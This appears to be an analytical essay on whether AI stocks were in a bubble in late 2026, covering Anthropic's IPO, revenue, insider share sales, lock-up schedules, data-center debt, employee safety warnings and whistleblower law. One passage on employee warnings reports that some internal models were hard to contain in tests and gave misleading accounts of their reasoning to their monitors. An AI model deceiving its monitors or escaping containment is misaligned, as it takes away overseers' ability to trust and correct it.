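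Michael Burry has been more pessimistic. In November 2025 he accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by overestimating how long their AI chips would last. A company that spends $30 billion on chips and spreads the cost over six years reports an expense of $5 billion a year. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the true expense is $10 billion a year. In a written discussion with the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark in January 2026, Burry recalled that a department store Warren Buffett once owned had to install an escalator because the store across the street had one, and neither store gained anything. Burry's later record is mixed, like that of most people who became famous for predicting 2008, but readers can check both arguments without trusting him.

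Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, a big investor in data centers, agreed that markets were on "high bubble alert" and that some investments would fail, but said that sentiment had become too negative overall, according to The Transcript (2026), in *High Alert*. The asset manager BlackRock thinks that investments in AI infrastructure are paying for themselves faster than before, according to *刚上市就套现130亿，7位创始人，集体抛售* (2026), an article in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报. The same article reports that the Chinese investment bank CICC worries that cloud companies keep adding computing power while paid uses for it grow more slowly than expected.

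### Revenue and the price of Anthropic's shares

The argument that AI has few practical uses, still common in 2025, is out of date. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A system that can help prove it can probably also do a great deal of work that businesses would pay for.

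The half-year total and the growth rates that Dina reports imply the following quarterly figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144 percent |
| Third | $17 billion | 47 percent |

Anthropic's costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) cites an $80 billion net loss for the first half of the year as a sign that AI companies are burning through cash. That loss is nearly five times the company's revenue for the period, so it was probably also mostly such charges,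 which use no cash.

In late November 2026 the market valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion in press reports that apparently include shares the company has promised but not yet issued. The higher figure is about 40 times the past year's sales. If investors would pay no more than 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn $60 billion a year to justify that valuation.

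| Profit on each dollar of sales | Yearly sales needed | Multiple of the third quarter's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $240 billion | 3.5 |
| 10 cents | $600 billion | 8.8 |

The first target is less than a year away if sales keep growing by 47 percent a quarter, and two years away if they grow by 17 percent. Neither is absurd for a company that has just more than tripled its sales in six months. The profit margin is harder to reach, because Anthropic currently has none and rivals with equally good models could force it to cut prices. This is Burry's escalator argument, and better models don't refute it, because customers might get most of the benefit of a very capable technology while the companies that built it earn an ordinary return.

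### Debt, and who would bear the losses

Lehman Brothers depended on short-term debt, while Anthropic has raised its money mainly by selling shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept an estimated $117 billion from its IPO and a simultaneous private sale. If its shares lose half their value, shareholders will be poorer, but they can't demand repayment, and the company will still have the cash.

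There is more debt elsewhere in the industry. In the roundup by 证券时报, the Chinese broker CITIC Securities sees the greatest danger at smaller companies that borrow heavily to rent out computing power. The American investment bank Jefferies is more worried about whether borrowers can refinance than about demand for computing.

Such a company might build a $10 billion data center with $8 billion of debt and rent it to an AI company. If the tenant leaves and the building and chips are then worth $6 billion, the owners lose their entire $2 billion investment and the lenders lose another $2 billion. Lenders might try to protect themselves by spreading their money over ten such companies, but if all ten rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, the loans will go bad together. Investors in CDOs made the same mistake when they relied on spreading their money over many mortgage pools.

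Some suppliers also finance their customers. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing to help pay the rent. In November, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the further financing Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. These deals can make demand look more independent than it is, much as CDOs did when they bought each other's tranches. But Anthropic also receives tens of billions of dollars a year from its customers, revenue that one CDO could not get from another.

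Losses on AI shares would fall on a wide group of people. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion combined (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*), and both have large businesses of their own to absorb a loss. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for small investors. Millions of others could come to own the shares through index funds in their retirement plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). A fall in share prices could therefore do wide damage without causing a banking panic, which would need lenders who had financed AI with money they could lose overnight.

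### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 29 percent in the month to November 17 (Duprey, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest IPO in history, at $81.3 billion before the banks took up extra shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

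| Date | Price of an Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| November 18 | $83, set by the company and its banks |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 |
| November 19, close | about $97 |
| November 20, close | under $89 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 |

Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the first trade had lost 27 percent in four trading days. Three brokers were still positive about the shares, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

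A bubble by definition ends in a sharp reversal, and these falls could be the start of one. They could also be just a bad autumn for the shares, since they are smaller than the 40 percent fall that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash. Investors also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to how well AI works. Tangermann lists high inflation, new tariffs, political hostility toward data centers after the midterm elections, and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. The shares fell on November 20, the day Anthropic's mathematician released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

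### What insiders can see

Anthropic's prospectus gave the public the company's quarterly revenue, costs and losses, but its staff know more. Some can see whether big customers are using Claude more or less each week, and what it costs to answer their requests. Some have worked with models that nobody outside the company has tried.

Knowing about an unreleased model is an advantage, but it could lead an employee to either buy or sell the company's shares. A model far better than investors expect is a reason to buy, though it may be a reason to sell if the company decides the model is too dangerous to offer to customers.

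An employee also knows little about the things that would determine whether the whole industry crashes. Someone at Anthropic can see its margins but not OpenAI's, and has no special insight into interest rates or whether a data center company in Texas can renew its loans. The auditors at New Century had the same difficulty because they knew only their own company's loans.

### What insiders have done with their shares

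Each of Anthropic's seven cofounders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sold 3,378,378 shares in the flotation, for about $280 million. It looked to Tangermann as though they "saw the writing on the wall," but he grants that nobody can know their motives. Headlines about founders selling while the shares fell were misleading, because Anthropic had disclosed the planned sale by November 10, before the fall. The banks paid the offer price of $83 a share whatever the market did afterward.

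The sales were also small. Amodei sold about 1.4 percent of his shares and kept stock worth nearly $20 billion. The founders together sold 0.18 percent of the company, while top executives at the banks in the 2008 share-sale study sold an average of 0.29 percent of their banks in the 15 months before house prices peaked. One Anthropic director, Chris Liddell, bought $5 million of shares at the offer price.

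Such a sale is weak evidence that a founder expects a crash if most optimists would have sold too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a founder privately expects one. If all pessimistic founders and 90 percent of optimistic ones would cash out 1.4 percent of their fortunes, the sale raises that chance only to 32 percent. From mid-May 2027 at the latest, the founders will be allowed to sell up to 29 percent of their restricted shares. If 80 percent of pessimists but only 30 percent of optimists would sell that much at once, a sale of that size would raise the chance to 53 percent. Even a sale that large might be meant to fund donations, because the founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares and charities usually need cash.

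Employees are harder to study. About 5,300 of them reportedly held $232 billion of equity at Anthropic's IPO, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). That averages $44 million each, though most must have much less. Lock-up terms limit how soon after the IPO they can sell their shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the schedule.

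| Date | Shares that insiders and early investors may start to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| After the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

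For comparison, the flotation put 1.127 billion shares on the market. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, and staff and the others who were free to sell could have sold at most 37 percent of those. The true figure may be far lower, but outsiders cannot find out because ordinary employees and consultants do not have to report their trades. Officers and directors do have to report theirs, and none had reported an open-market sale by November 26, according to Novaknown.

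A wave of selling on these dates would be weak evidence that the sellers have doubts. At Lehman, Richard Fuld's sales jumped when old stock awards became available. Employees who have waited years to buy a house will sell on the first day they can. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* points out that staff at Cerebras, an AI chip company that went public about six months before Anthropic, have lost a lot of money if they kept their shares. That gives employees another reason to sell early. Others will sell to diversify, as many bank executives did.

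Insiders can also sell too early. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Less than a year later, OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

The most informative evidence would be that staff who see customers' usage sold many more shares than staff who do not, when both groups held similar amounts and were free to sell on the same day. What they saw would then be a likely explanation. Only Anthropic and the firms that handle its employees' accounts could make that comparison. The law also discourages such selling, since employees may not trade on important unpublished information about the company.

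### Warnings about danger

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first."

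Two of his former colleagues supported parts of this while still working at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

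In late November more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release some of their models. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that these models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some gave misleading accounts of their own reasoning to the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements.

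These warnings are more open than any from the mortgage business before 2007. Hubinger and Marks used their own names and kept their jobs, at least at first, and the heads of both companies have described similar dangers in public. If a Countrywide executive had publicly put the chance of disaster at 10 percent, it would have caused a run on the company.

Marketing can't explain why employees of AI companies accuse their own executives of greed, or why many researchers were already worried before the boom. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Talk of frightening power might still help to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes both companies trying to persuade investors that their products are worth enormous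 sums while assuring governments that the risks are acceptable.

This evidence is limited. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so the people who signed the July letter are a minority of the industry, and Axios's sources may be more worried than their colleagues. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment that nobody can check against a record of similar events. Personal investments don't show how worried insiders are either, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would make both Anthropic's shares and the money from selling them worthless.

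The danger could still affect AI companies' valuations. If OpenAI and Anthropic have to withhold their best models, they will have spent heavily on products they cannot sell, and Mills notes that this could slow the AI boom considerably. An employee who believes the models are extraordinarily powerful but that nobody will be able to release them might have good reason to sell their shares. They would be betting that caution or regulation will prevent a release, rather than that the technology will fail.

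### Equity, confidentiality and the law

Equity can keep people quiet. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $5 million of shares by losing the job, and speaking out carries a 20 percent chance of dismissal. The expected cost is $1 million. The average award from the SEC's whistleblower program in fiscal 2025 was $1.25 million, so the engineer would need an 80 percent chance of an award to break even, compared with 2.3 percent for the junior analyst in the earlier example. Once the engineer owns the shares outright and can sell them, the effect reverses, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. Stock market listings may therefore lead to more public warnings.

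Confidentiality terms are a second obstacle. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Employees still have to keep trade secrets, which can include almost everything about an unreleased model. They can say they are afraid, as Coxon did, but the test results that would convince a skeptic are usually confidential. SEC rules, however, forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities law violations to the agency.

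California's SB 53, a law specifically for AI companies, has been in effect since January 2026. It protects, but does not reward, employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and they must report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A researcher like Coxon, who trained models and announced a resignation on social media, would probably not be covered.

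Anthropic's flotation gave its employees another option, which is to report possible securities violations. As a public company, it comes under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that Eileen Foster used against Bank of America, and it has to describe its risks honestly in its prospectus. If a company called its controls reliable in its prospectus when internal tests had shown that they often failed, an employee could report this and might earn an award. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling, the employee should go to the SEC before relying on the stronger protections of the Dodd-Frank Act. Someone who only thinks that the shares are too expensive, or that the company underestimates the risk of extinction, has no violation to report.

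### Preparing for a bust

In a forum debate in late 2025, one participant argued that AI was very probably in a bubble, and that its collapse should make people who work on AI safety reconsider their belief that machines will soon match human abilities. The participant expected believers to make excuses instead, by reinterpreting old predictions or moving the date back each year, and urged them to rethink before the crash. Part of the argument was that AI had little practical value to businesses, a claim Anthropic's sales have since disproved.

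Others replied that even a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within the decade would justify an AI safety field with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. A critic answered that the same money could reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war, and that some proposals for making AI safe might do harm. Another participant pointed out that AI could justify high share prices by making office workers more productive, even if it never matched their abilities.

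That last point also limits what people could learn from a crash. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that transformative AI is close, and sees a 50 percent chance of a crash if it is close and an 80 percent chance if it is not. After a crash, the 30 percent should fall to 21 percent. A crash that began with unpaid data center loans should change the estimate less than one that began when new models stopped improving.

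The same writer was confident that a crash would not dry up the field's funding, but that looks less certain now. Anthropic's founders own about $142 billion of its shares and have pledged to give away 80 percent, or roughly $114 billion. If the shares fell 70 percent, the pledges would be worth $34 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may spend much of the money on other causes. A safety organization that hires people this year in the expectation of those gifts is betting heavily on one company's share price, and it could reduce the risk by asking donors for cash now.
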